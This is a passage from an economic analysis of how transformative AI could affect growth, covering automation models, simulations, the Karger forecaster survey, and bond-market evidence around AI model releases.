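People still do most of the work in the scenarios described so far. Even in the previous section's extreme scenario, AI does only 30 percent of the work by 2030. If machines could do nearly all the work, growth could speed up, because an economy can use its output to build more machines but not to make more workers.

### Growth with and without workers

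In most growth models, production needs both machines and people:

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents are the income shares from earlier examples. If firms double their machines and the workforce stays the same, output rises by 32 percent. Doubling the machines again adds another 32 percent but costs twice as much. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless technology improves or the workforce expands.

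Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what happens when labour stops being essential. In the simplest case, machines can do anything that people can:

output = (M × K) + (B × L)

M is what one unit of machinery produces in a year without workers, and B is what one worker produces. Doubling the machines now doubles everything they produce, however many there already are. As they accumulate, the workers' part becomes a negligible share of the total, and growth approaches a constant rate:

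growth = (share of output invested × M) − share of machinery that wears out each year

The table assumes that firms invest 25 percent of output and that 5 percent of machinery wears out each year.

| Yearly output from $1 of machinery (M) | Growth per year | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | 2% | 33 |
| $0.50 | 7.5% | 10 |
| $1.00 | 20% | 4 |
| $1.40 | 30% | 3 |

The top row uses roughly today's ratio of output to capital. Machines that replaced every worker but produced no more per dollar than today's capital would leave growth at about 2 percent. Replacing labour removes the diminishing returns, but the rate of growth then depends on how cheaply machines can produce more machines. If research also raises M, growth keeps accelerating. For example, if M starts at $0.40 and rises by 5 percent a year, growth goes from 5 percent to 16 percent in fifteen years.

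Machines don't have to be perfect replacements for workers for this to happen. The condition in Trammell and Korinek's review is that capital and labour become gross substitutes, meaning that if the cost of machines falls by 10 percent relative to that of workers, firms use over 10 percent more machines per worker. Most estimates for today's economy put that increase at 10 percent or less.

Natural resources could still hold growth back. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely soon, because resources receive less than 5 percent of income and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. If resources keep a 5 percent share and machines earn the rest, the long-run growth rate is:

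growth = TFP growth ÷ resources' share of income

With TFP growing by 1 percent a year, economic growth eventually approaches 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital's share is a third. However, if the economy starts from the top row of the table, this would take more than a century, because output per dollar of machinery would rise by less than 1 percent a year. Any forecast of rapid growth in the next two decades therefore also depends on machines being far more productive than today's capital.

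*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats thinking and physical action as separate, complementary inputs. In the model, once AI can do all the thinking, computers and robots become the scarce input, and output can grow only as fast as their number does.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in nearly all these models, but wages may rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If robots have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, total wages rise. But wages can fall if robots become so profitable that firms stop buying equipment for people, or if land and other resources run short. GDP per person could therefore be far higher than it would have been without transformative AI, while most workers gain little.

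### When AI does the research

AI could also speed up growth by improving technology, including AI itself. Whether this feedback gets stronger or dies out depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the earlier example of the idea production function, research input had to rise by 3 percent for each 1 percent improvement in technology to keep progress at the same rate.

If machines do all the research but production still needs workers, better technology raises output, which funds more research machines. But a 1 percent improvement in technology funds only about 1 percent more machines, and the feedback fades because sustaining it would require 3 percent more. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third to half of the population growth rate. If the population grows by 0.5 percent a year, technology would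 grow by 0.25 percent a year instead of 0.17 percent.

In the short run, AI could greatly increase research capacity. One estimate is that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would grow 64-fold in five years. Even a temporary increase in research on this scale could hasten the development of machines that replace workers in production.

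Ideas also get harder to find at different rates in different fields. Across the whole economy, 1 percent more research input eventually improves technology by about a third of a percent. The figure might be three fifths of a percent for AI, because a laboratory can copy its best researcher instead of hiring less able ones. For software it appears to be above 1 percent, and for computer chips about 5 percent. Trammell and Korinek caution that the last two figures leave out what these fields gain from discoveries elsewhere. If the figures are right, each improvement enables a larger one, and progress in these fields could accelerate even if the number of people doesn't grow.

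Automating production strengthens the feedback. When technology improves by 1 percent, firms also accumulate more capital, and in the long run capital rises by:

1 percent ÷ (1 − capital's exponent in production)

With an exponent of 0.4, capital rises by 1.67 percent, less than the 3 percent that research needs. The feedback becomes explosive once the exponent passes two thirds. In the previous section's extreme scenario, capital's share of income reaches only 55 percent by 2030, so even fully automated research would not make the feedback explosive at that point if the economy-wide estimate of research productivity is right.

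Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine several such loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. If 1 percent more research input eventually makes software 0.6 percent better and chips 0.5 percent better, neither loop would sustain itself alone. But better software and better chips both let a laboratory run more AI researchers, so research input rises by 1.1 percent, more than the original 1 percent, and progress speeds up. Higher output adds another loop by paying for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research.

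In one simulation based on recent trends in AI, software research becomes fully automated while automation in other sectors reaches only 5 percent. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth in its equations becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

A six-year explosion requires virtual researchers to be useful in enormous numbers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether a field has a thousand or a billion of them. But if an experiment takes a month, a billion researchers still have to wait a month for the result. The article argues that an explosion remains likely but that extrapolations from past research teams are implausible.

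Trammell and Korinek add that AI may need information that only real economic activity generates, such as what workers learn on the job. Research would then depend on the size of the economy again, and the strong feedback found in software would weaken. Low expected profits could also be a limit, since a company has little reason to pay for an invention that a better one will replace within weeks.

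According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI already writes most of the code inside the companies that develop it and is on track to do most of their research within a few years. This supports the assumption that AI will soon automate software research, but it is weaker evidence about how much progress each extra researcher would add.

### Two simulations

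Epoch AI's GATE model starts with investment in computing power, converts that into the share of tasks that AI can do, and calculates the effect on output. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that under the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The article says that explosive growth was expected, but not so early.

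A small calculation shows how partial automation can have such a large effect. Suppose that people do every task at first, that tasks are equally important, and that an abundance of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another (an elasticity of substitution of one half). If machines become unlimited for some tasks and everyone moves to the remaining ones, output is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (share of tasks left to people)²

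Automating 30 percent of tasks doubles output, and automating half quadruples it. The economy grows by nearly 20 percent a year if the doubling takes four years, but by less than 4 percent if it takes twenty. Growth falls back afterwards unless automation continues. GATE's high growth rates therefore depend heavily on how fast AI spreads and how quickly firms can supply the machines.

A single GATE run gives only the path with AI. To measure AI's effect, a forecaster has to run the model again with the automated share fixed at its starting value. People then remain essential, and growth depends only on the model's assumptions about the workforce, investment and ordinary technology.

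The RAND study by Sytsma compares the Tool World described earlier, where AI remains an assistant, with an Agent World, where AI can replace workers and researchers, and developers can copy it as needed. Sytsma used a Monte Carlo method, drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times and simulating both worlds from 2025 to 2045 for each draw. Annual growth is higher in Agent World by an average of 3.8 percentage points, but the median difference is 2.6 points.

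The median difference in growth is a better guide to a typical outcome than the average, which is much higher because growth explodes in a minority of runs. These runs have an even larger effect on average GDP. If Tool World grew by 2 percent a year, a steady difference of 2.6 points would make Agent World 1.7 times as large after twenty years, and 3.8 points would make it 2.1 times as large. But Sytsma reports that Agent World is three to four times as large on average by the end, and larger by several orders of magnitude in some runs.

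The results depend most on how many AI agents a given amount of computing power can run and on what share of its income the economy invests in computing. These inputs play the same roles as M and the investment share in the simple growth equation above. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World because its agents are inefficient and have little computing power. In runs where agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045.

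Some of the difference follows from the definitions, as Sytsma acknowledges. By assumption, population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World. The simulations show how large the gap could be if AI can replace people, but they provide no evidence that it will.

### The case for slower growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) showed that growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything. Spending shifts towards whatever machines can't do, as it shifted from office work to care in the previous section's example. These remaining tasks can also be a bottleneck that prevents explosive growth when AI automates research.

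Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much these "weak links" matter. Using American data from the past seventy years, they find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, private business would have had almost no TFP growth between then and 2023, even with machines still improving at those tasks.

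The model also explains why the benefits of automation arrive slowly. A firm replaces a worker when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves nothing at first. The gains come later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Even then, the tasks that people still do limit total output.

When Jones and Tonetti project this process forward, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5 percent a year or more. But output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. Their projections for the next 75 years are very similar whether machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite, or people always keep a few tasks.

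These gains are smaller than AI's full effect, because the comparison path assumes that growth continues at its past rate, and past growth came from steady automation. If stopping all further automation also ended growth in output per person, the gap in 2060 would be about 130 percent instead of 19 percent (assuming that output per person otherwise grows by 1.67 percent a year). A world without AI would presumably still have conventional software and robots, so the gap relative to that world would be between these two figures.

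The projection also relies on past rates of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did at different dates. They call the results very preliminary and expect the numbers to change. The historical case for bottlenecks is strong, but AI could still spread to new tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are growing explosively and that a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive economic growth. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

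- Firms automate quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on messy jobs, personal relationships or scarce physical goods.
- The extra output finds buyers, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

If each condition had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be only 17 percent. But some of them would tend to occur together, since an AI that could automate research would also help firms automate other work. The last condition may not be necessary. In the simple equation, growth is 20 percent if machinery produces output worth its own cost every year, even if technology never improves.

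The investment condition is harder to meet. At today's ratio of output to capital, growth of 15 percent a year would require investing about 70 percent of GDP. Machines that produced $0.80 a year for each dollar they cost would lower that share to 25 percent, but this is almost three times what today's capital produces. AI software may improve that fast, but most of the capital stock consists of buildings, vehicles and equipment, which improve more slowly.

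Moll and Imas point out that even 4.7 percent annual growth would be a massive change, because it would double the economy in fifteen years. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average about 6 percent over the next ten for the economy to double in that time. For the economy to become ten times as large, growth over those ten years would have to average about 25 percent.

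#### Replies from the other side

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that standard models predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They find that, with realistic inputs, this holds whether or not larger economies are more efficient, and even if investment takes time, so construction delays alone are a weak objection to the prediction.

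They also argue that rapid automation can raise growth enormously for a short period. This answers the weak-links argument well, because the remaining human tasks can eventually limit output without preventing a decade of very fast growth. In the calculation for GATE, output quadruples even though people remain essential to half the tasks. If that takes ten years, growth averages almost 15 percent a year.

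Both replies assume that AI can already do most tasks. Moll and Imas mainly doubt that firms will automate so widely within fifteen years, and Jones and Tonetti expect automation to spread slowly, based on past experience. Robots will probably take longer than software, and many jobs involve dealing with people or physical objects. Growth of 4 to 5 percent therefore seems more plausible than 10 percent for the next decade or so, but the case for the lower range becomes much weaker if AI starts replacing people in most occupations.

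Current data can't settle the disagreement. Trammell and Korinek find that capital and labour are still complements, growth is not rising, and any increase in capital's share of income is modest and has other plausible causes. This fits Moll and Imas's view. But if the explosion starts inside AI laboratories, ordinary economic statistics would give little warning.

### How much the baseline matters

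As the projections to 2050 showed, if a forecaster predicts total growth with AI separately from the baseline, an error in the baseline changes the estimated gap between the two. This error matters less when AI's effect is larger.

An economy that grows by 15 percent a year for ten years ends up with 3.3 times the output it would have had at 2 percent growth, and 3.7 times the output it would have had at 1 percent, so AI has transformed the economy under either baseline. The table compares this with smaller effects.

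| Growth with AI, per year | Gap after ten years, if growth without AI is 2% | Gap if it is 1% | How many times larger the gap becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 2% | 13% | 6 |
| 4.5% | 27% | 41% | 1.5 |
| 15% | 232% | 266% | 1.15 |
| 30% | 1,031% | 1,148% | 1.1 |

The baseline error is the same in every row. Assuming 1 percent growth instead of 2 percent makes the comparison economy about 9 percent smaller after ten years. That error is several times larger than an AI effect of 1 or 2 percent, but it makes little difference when AI more than triples output. Moll and Imas's range lies between these cases. At 4.5 percent growth, AI has a large effect relative to either baseline, but the size of that effect remains quite uncertain.

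In forecasts of explosive growth, the starting date matters more than the baseline growth rate. If growth jumps from 2 to 15 percent one year later than expected, output at the end of the decade is 11 percent lower than forecast. That is slightly more than the effect of misjudging baseline growth by one percentage point for all ten years. A forecaster who expects an explosion should therefore spend more effort on estimating when machines will replace workers than on whether ordinary growth would be 1.7 or 2.0 percent.

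The baseline matters again if AI progress is only slower in the comparison world. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages eventually make automation profitable even if robots never get cheaper. Suppose capital is worth $700,000 per worker, receives 40 percent of income, and wears out as fast as robots do. In their model, a robot that can do everything a worker does is then worth building if it costs less than about $1.05 million. A robot that costs twice as much becomes profitable when capital per worker has doubled, which takes 42 years at 1.67 percent growth. Both paths would then end in full automation, and the gap between them would come from how many years sooner the path with faster AI progress got there.

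## Asking forecasters and reading market prices

Models show how much growth would follow from a given set of assumptions about AI. To find out how likely people think those assumptions are, researchers can survey forecasters or infer investors' expectations from market prices. They still need to estimate the economy's path without transformative AI for comparison, because growth forecasts and interest rates reflect everything people expect, including some effect of AI.

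### The 2026 survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only 3 percent of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent.

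Respondents first read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and it writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
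- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions cover what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would adopt it. They estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast the economy under it. They also gave an unconditional forecast, which reflects everything they expect, including the chance of each scenario. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

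| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Labour productivity growth per year by 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | – | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Working hours that use generative AI, 2050 | 25% | 45% | 62% | 40% |

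Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 or over who have or want a job. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

The other groups gave similar unconditional forecasts but expected more growth from rapid progress. For 2045–49, the median forecast under that scenario is 3.5 percent a year among economists, 4.0 among superforecasters, 4.5 among the public and 5.3 among AI experts. None of these is close to the 30 percent that Davidson calls explosive. The economists' figure is below the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable for the next decade or so.

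Economists wrote that firms adopt new technology slowly and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips would hold growth back. They were also far from certain. Karger and colleagues report that, under rapid AI progress, the typical economist's 80 percent range for growth in 2045–49 runs from 1 to 7 percent.

The survey showed respondents charts of historical data next to each question, which may have pulled their forecasts towards the past. A separate expert panel that answered in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely but gave similar economic forecasts.

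#### Checking the answers for consistency

Karger and colleagues checked that each person's probabilities added up to 100 percent and that the unconditional forecast was consistent with the forecasts for the three scenarios. Someone who expects growth of 2, 3 and 5 percent in the three scenarios cannot expect 6 percent overall. The researchers asked people to revise inconsistent answers and, if someone did not, dropped the forecasts that failed certain checks and kept the rest. The group results changed little.

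The economists' medians are also consistent with one another. Weighting the growth forecasts for 2025–29 by the scenario probabilities gives:

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) = 2.5 percent

This is only a rough check, because medians don't have to average out in this way even when every individual is consistent.

People find it harder to give consistent ranges. A forecaster might contradict themselves by putting the chance of rapid progress at 30 percent, expecting growth of about 8 percent if it happens, and putting the chance of growth above 4 percent at only 10 percent. When the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, they found between 11 and 21 percent of the distributions inconsistent, depending on the question. They left these out when they analysed the sources of uncertainty.

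### Why 2.5 minus 2.0 is not the effect of AI

The economists' unconditional forecast is half a percentage point above the 2.0 percent typical of official and private projections. That difference leaves out part of AI's contribution to growth, because some official projections, such as CBO's, already include a small boost from AI.

Forecasters also disagree about things other than AI. The White House budget office projects 2.8 percent growth for 2025–29, so the same subtraction would imply that AI lowers growth by 0.3 percentage points. For 2045–49, the two long-run projections that Karger and colleagues cite are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economists still forecast 2.5 percent, so AI's apparent contribution would roughly double.

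The economists also expect fewer people to work than CBO does. If participation is 1 percentage point lower in 2030, the labour force is 1.6 percent smaller. With labour receiving 60 percent of income, output is about 1 percent lower, which lowers annual growth by 0.2 points over five years. The economists must therefore be more optimistic about something else, which could be AI, ordinary research or investment.

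It is better to compare two forecasts by the same people, because their views on immigration and ageing then largely cancel out. The median forecast for slow progress also happens to be 2.0 percent, so subtracting it from the unconditional forecast again gives 0.5 points. This is roughly how much extra growth the forecasters expect from the chance that AI progresses faster than in the slow scenario. Their forecast for rapid progress is 1.3 points higher than their forecast for slow progress.

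Comparisons of GDP levels need the same care. Karger and colleagues calculate that real GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion under rapid progress, 25 percent above the $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. But that forecast already includes a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress. If growth under slow progress stayed at 2.0 percent, GDP in 2050 would be about $38.7 trillion, and GDP under rapid progress would be 41 percent higher than that.

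### Counting the lost jobs

Karger and colleagues say that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. They multiply the 4.2-point gap in participation between the rapid and slow scenarios by today's 270 million Americans aged 16 or over, which gives 11 million people, and then round down. The table repeats the calculation with other comparison rates.

| Comparison | Participation rate | Gap to rapid progress | People |
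|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' unconditional forecast for 2050 | 58.3% | 3.3 points | 9 million |
| Economists' slow scenario for 2050 | 59.2% | 4.2 points | 11 million |
| Actual rate in February 2026 | 62.0% | 7.0 points | 19 million |
| CBO's projection for 2046–50 | 62.1% | 7.1 points | 19 million |

Using CBO's projection instead of the slow scenario as the baseline adds 8 million people to AI's apparent effect, although the forecast for rapid progress is the same. The extra people come from the 2.9-point gap between the two baselines. Economists may expect more retirement than CBO does, in which case those people shouldn't be counted. They may also expect even slow progress to push some people out of work, in which case a comparison with no AI at all should include them.

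The survey can't separate these explanations because its slow scenario still includes a lot of AI use. In that scenario, economists expect workers to use generative AI for a quarter of their hours by 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. CBO's projection may also include some effect of AI on the labour force. The 11 million figure is the better measure of the effect of rapid rather than slow progress, but neither figure measures the effect of AI compared with no AI.

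Counting only the people who leave the labour force also misses those who stay in it but can't find work. Under rapid progress, 6 percent of a smaller labour force would be unemployed in 2050, compared with 5 percent under slow progress. Including this difference raises the loss to about 12 million jobs. Population growth would raise it further.

All these figures assume rapid progress, which economists consider unlikely. Their unconditional forecast for labor force participation is 0.9 percentage points below the slow scenario, a difference of about 2.4 million people.

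### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast describes the worlds in which a scenario comes true. Those worlds may differ from worlds where it doesn't in ways that AI did not cause. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this in their job calculation.

A hypothetical forecaster considers 100 equally likely futures, half with open trade and half with a trade war. Rapid AI progress is more common with open trade, because AI companies can buy chips from abroad. In either case, rapid AI progress adds exactly 1 percentage point to growth.

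| | Futures with rapid progress | Growth | Futures with slower progress | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade | 15 | 3.5% | 35 | 2.5% |
| Trade war | 5 | 2.5% | 45 | 1.5% |
| All | 20 | 3.25% | 80 | 1.94% |

The forecaster should answer 3.25 percent for rapid progress and 1.94 percent for slower progress. AI causes only 1 point of the 1.3-point difference. The other 0.3 comes from open trade, which is more common in the futures with rapid progress. Consistency checks would not reveal trade's contribution, because the two answers together fit an unconditional forecast of 2.2 percent.

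The difference between the two answers can also understate AI's effect. If governments spend heavily on AI when they fear a war, rapid progress will be more common in futures where conflict holds growth back.

#### Better questions

Changing the question can reduce the problem. Instead of "How fast will the economy grow if AI progress is rapid?", a survey could use one of these:

- "Imagine two economies with the same population, trade policy and wars until 2035. AI progress is rapid in one and slow in the other. How fast does each grow?"
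- "Suppose that in 2027 researchers discover a purely technical reason why AI can't improve any further. How large will GDP be in 2035? How large will it be if they find no such obstacle?"
- "By what percentage will GDP in 2035 be higher or lower than if firms could use only the AI systems on sale at the end of 2026?"

The first version holds background conditions fixed, but it should fix only those that AI does not influence. If AI would change trade policy, for instance, holding trade policy fixed leaves out part of AI's effect. In the second version, AI progress ends because of something unrelated to the economy, so forecasters have no reason to imagine a recession or war along with it. In the third, forecasters estimate the gap directly.

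Researchers should also calculate the difference between each forecaster's slow-progress and rapid-progress forecasts before taking a median. Suppose three forecasters expect growth of 1, 2 and 3 percent under slow progress and, in the same order, 5, 3 and 3.5 percent under rapid progress. The two medians differ by 1.5 points, but the median of the individual differences is 1 point.

Karger and colleagues worded their policy questions more like causal questions. They told respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation, ignoring the political conditions that might lead a government to adopt it. One policy was a federal programme, funded by a sales tax, that would spend 0.4 percent of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure. The median economist expected it to add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, compared with adopting none of the six policies in the survey.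 The scenario without these policies still includes everything private companies do with AI.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a poll of European economists about AI's effect on world growth over the next decade. 64 percent chose "increase (to 4-6%)", but many added in comments that they expected a smaller increase. Apparently they agreed with the direction, and no other option was closer to the size they expected.

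### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events, and it combines their forecasts. One question asks in which year world output will first exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. As in the bet over American growth, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that this question had only 144 participants in June 2026, compared with over 1,900 for a question about when general AI will arrive.

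As with that bet, forecasters can answer without estimating how the economy would have grown if transformative AI had never arrived, but their answers don't isolate AI's contribution. They include any chance of reaching 30 percent growth another way, such as through brain emulation.

A platform could estimate a gap by asking two questions about world output in 2040, one assuming that general AI arrives by 2035 and the other assuming that it doesn't. Only one assumption can come true, so nobody could score the other forecast. The answers would also be conditional forecasts, with the same problem as the survey. A pair of questions based on a purely technical obstacle to general AI would come closer to a causal estimate, but would be even harder to score.

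### What interest rates should show

Investors also forecast growth when they decide how much to pay for long-term bonds. Chow and colleagues argue that people would save less if they expected either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to be ten times richer in twenty years gain little from saving now and would rather borrow, while people who expect everyone to be dead by then have no reason to save. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) rise.

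A standard formula from growth theory, the Ramsey rule, expresses this:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (γ × expected growth of consumption per person)

Impatience is how much people prefer consumption now to the same consumption a year later. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves what an extra dollar is worth to them. With γ at 1, impatience of 1 percent, no risk of extinction and growth of 1.7 percent, the real interest rate is 2.7 percent. If everyone were certain of 30 percent growth, the rate would be 31 percent. Uncertainty about future income lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution.

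The formula is misleading when investors think an explosion is possible but not certain. Consider a bond that pays $1, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. If there is a 50 percent chance that extinction or extreme abundance will make that dollar worthless to its owner, investors will pay half as much for the bond. Halving the price raises the yield by 2.3 percentage points a year. In general:

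rise in yield ≈ −ln(1 − probability) ÷ years until the bond pays

| Chance that the dollar is worthless in 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

In the original version of their argument, from January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. If the Ramsey rule holds, low rates are strong evidence that investors did not consider explosive growth likely. But they are weak evidence that investors saw less than a 10 percent chance of it, because a 10 percent chance would raise the yield by only about a third of a percentage point.

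To detect such a small rise, a researcher has to know what the interest rate would be if no one expected transformative AI. Under the Ramsey rule, that rate depends on ordinary growth. With γ equal to 1, lowering expected growth from 2.0 to 1.7 percent lowers the no-AI interest rate by 0.3 percentage points, which almost cancels the effect of a 10 percent chance of explosion. Ordinary baselines therefore differ enough to hide the effect of a modest belief in transformative AI.

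#### Whether growth raises rates in practice

Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields tended to precede faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Even the British data, the longest of the four, cover only 1985 to 2022, less than two full twenty-year periods. The researchers found similar results in 89 countries when they estimated real yields by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative link between real rates and growth.

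The link could also fail for the kind of growth AI brings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". In some models, growth consists of new kinds of goods. If AI might lead to treatments that add decades of healthy life, people could want to save more to afford them, even if they expect to be rich.

A second objection is that transformative AI could lower interest rates by redistributing wealth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, AI in this model shifts wealth towards holders of risky assets such as shares. Bond buyers who miss those gains, or whose wages fall, may expect to consume less, so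 they save more and the safe rate falls. If Maresca is right, low rates are not evidence against transformative AI.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues explain that faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi study changes in bond yields over a few weeks, so they don't need to know what the interest rate would be without AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If a release changes what investors expect from AI, bond yields should move around that date.

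Yields on American government bonds fell around the release of AI models. The average fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts often test a model early.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the many kinds of bond they tested, a result this strong would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time for the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. For 30 trading days either side, the figure is 13 percent.

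They then used Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive to separate good news from bad. The median date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17. The chance of such a result with random dates is under 1 percent for the shorter period and 4 percent for the longer one.

The comparison path here is how yields moved around random dates in the same years. Those yields already reflect whatever investors believed about AI, so the study can detect changes in belief but not the total growth investors expect from AI. The random dates also overlap with AI news. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, about one every 16 trading days, and the longer period around each release covers 61 trading days, so the periods overlap. Andrews and Farboodi separate them statistically, but this works fully only if every release has the same effect.

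Individual events could also distort such a small sample. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4. Leaving out any single date barely changes the results, but leaving out some combinations of two or three makes them statistically insignificant. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia also showed no clear reaction, which is another reason for caution.

#### Why yields might fall

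With γ set to 2, the simplest version of the theory gives two possible explanations for the average fall. Each release may have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or it may have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 percentage points. The second number is twice the first because the Ramsey rule multiplies growth by γ.

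Neither explanation is plausible for all 30 releases together. Under the first, the releases lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Under the second, they lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 percentage points. Investors would have needed to put that chance at 2.9 percent or more at the start, or about 59 percent over thirty years, before most of them had heard of ChatGPT.

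Long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked bonds with the same maturity, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation. If only the chance of an extreme outcome had changed, the prices of both would have changed in equal proportion.

Andrews and Farboodi find these magnitudes surprisingly large and consider other explanations, including Maresca's. In another, the economist Ricardo Caballero argues that AI mostly enriches wealthy households, which save a large share of their gains, and that this extra saving pushes interest rates down. Under either explanation, yields could fall even though investors expect faster growth.

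The type of release may matter as well. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on an earlier version of the study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A general increase in AI's abilities would not alone explain this difference.

Another puzzle is that yields did not rise around the 13 releases that Andrews and Farboodi classify as bad news. They suggest that these releases were merely less good. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI will match human intelligence by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "bad" releases and 1.3 points around the good ones, although nearly all of this change came in 2022 and 2023.

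The study is reasonable evidence that AI releases move bond markets. But faster expected growth could either raise or lower yields, so the direction of the movement doesn't show how investors changed their growth forecasts.

A last explanation is that growth from AI would make American government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the fundamental value of that debt by $1.3 trillion. If investors fully accounted for this, yields would fall by about 0.7 points. An extra 0.5 points of growth would hold federal debt near 124 percent of GDP, whereas in CBO's baseline it rises to 172 percent by 2055.

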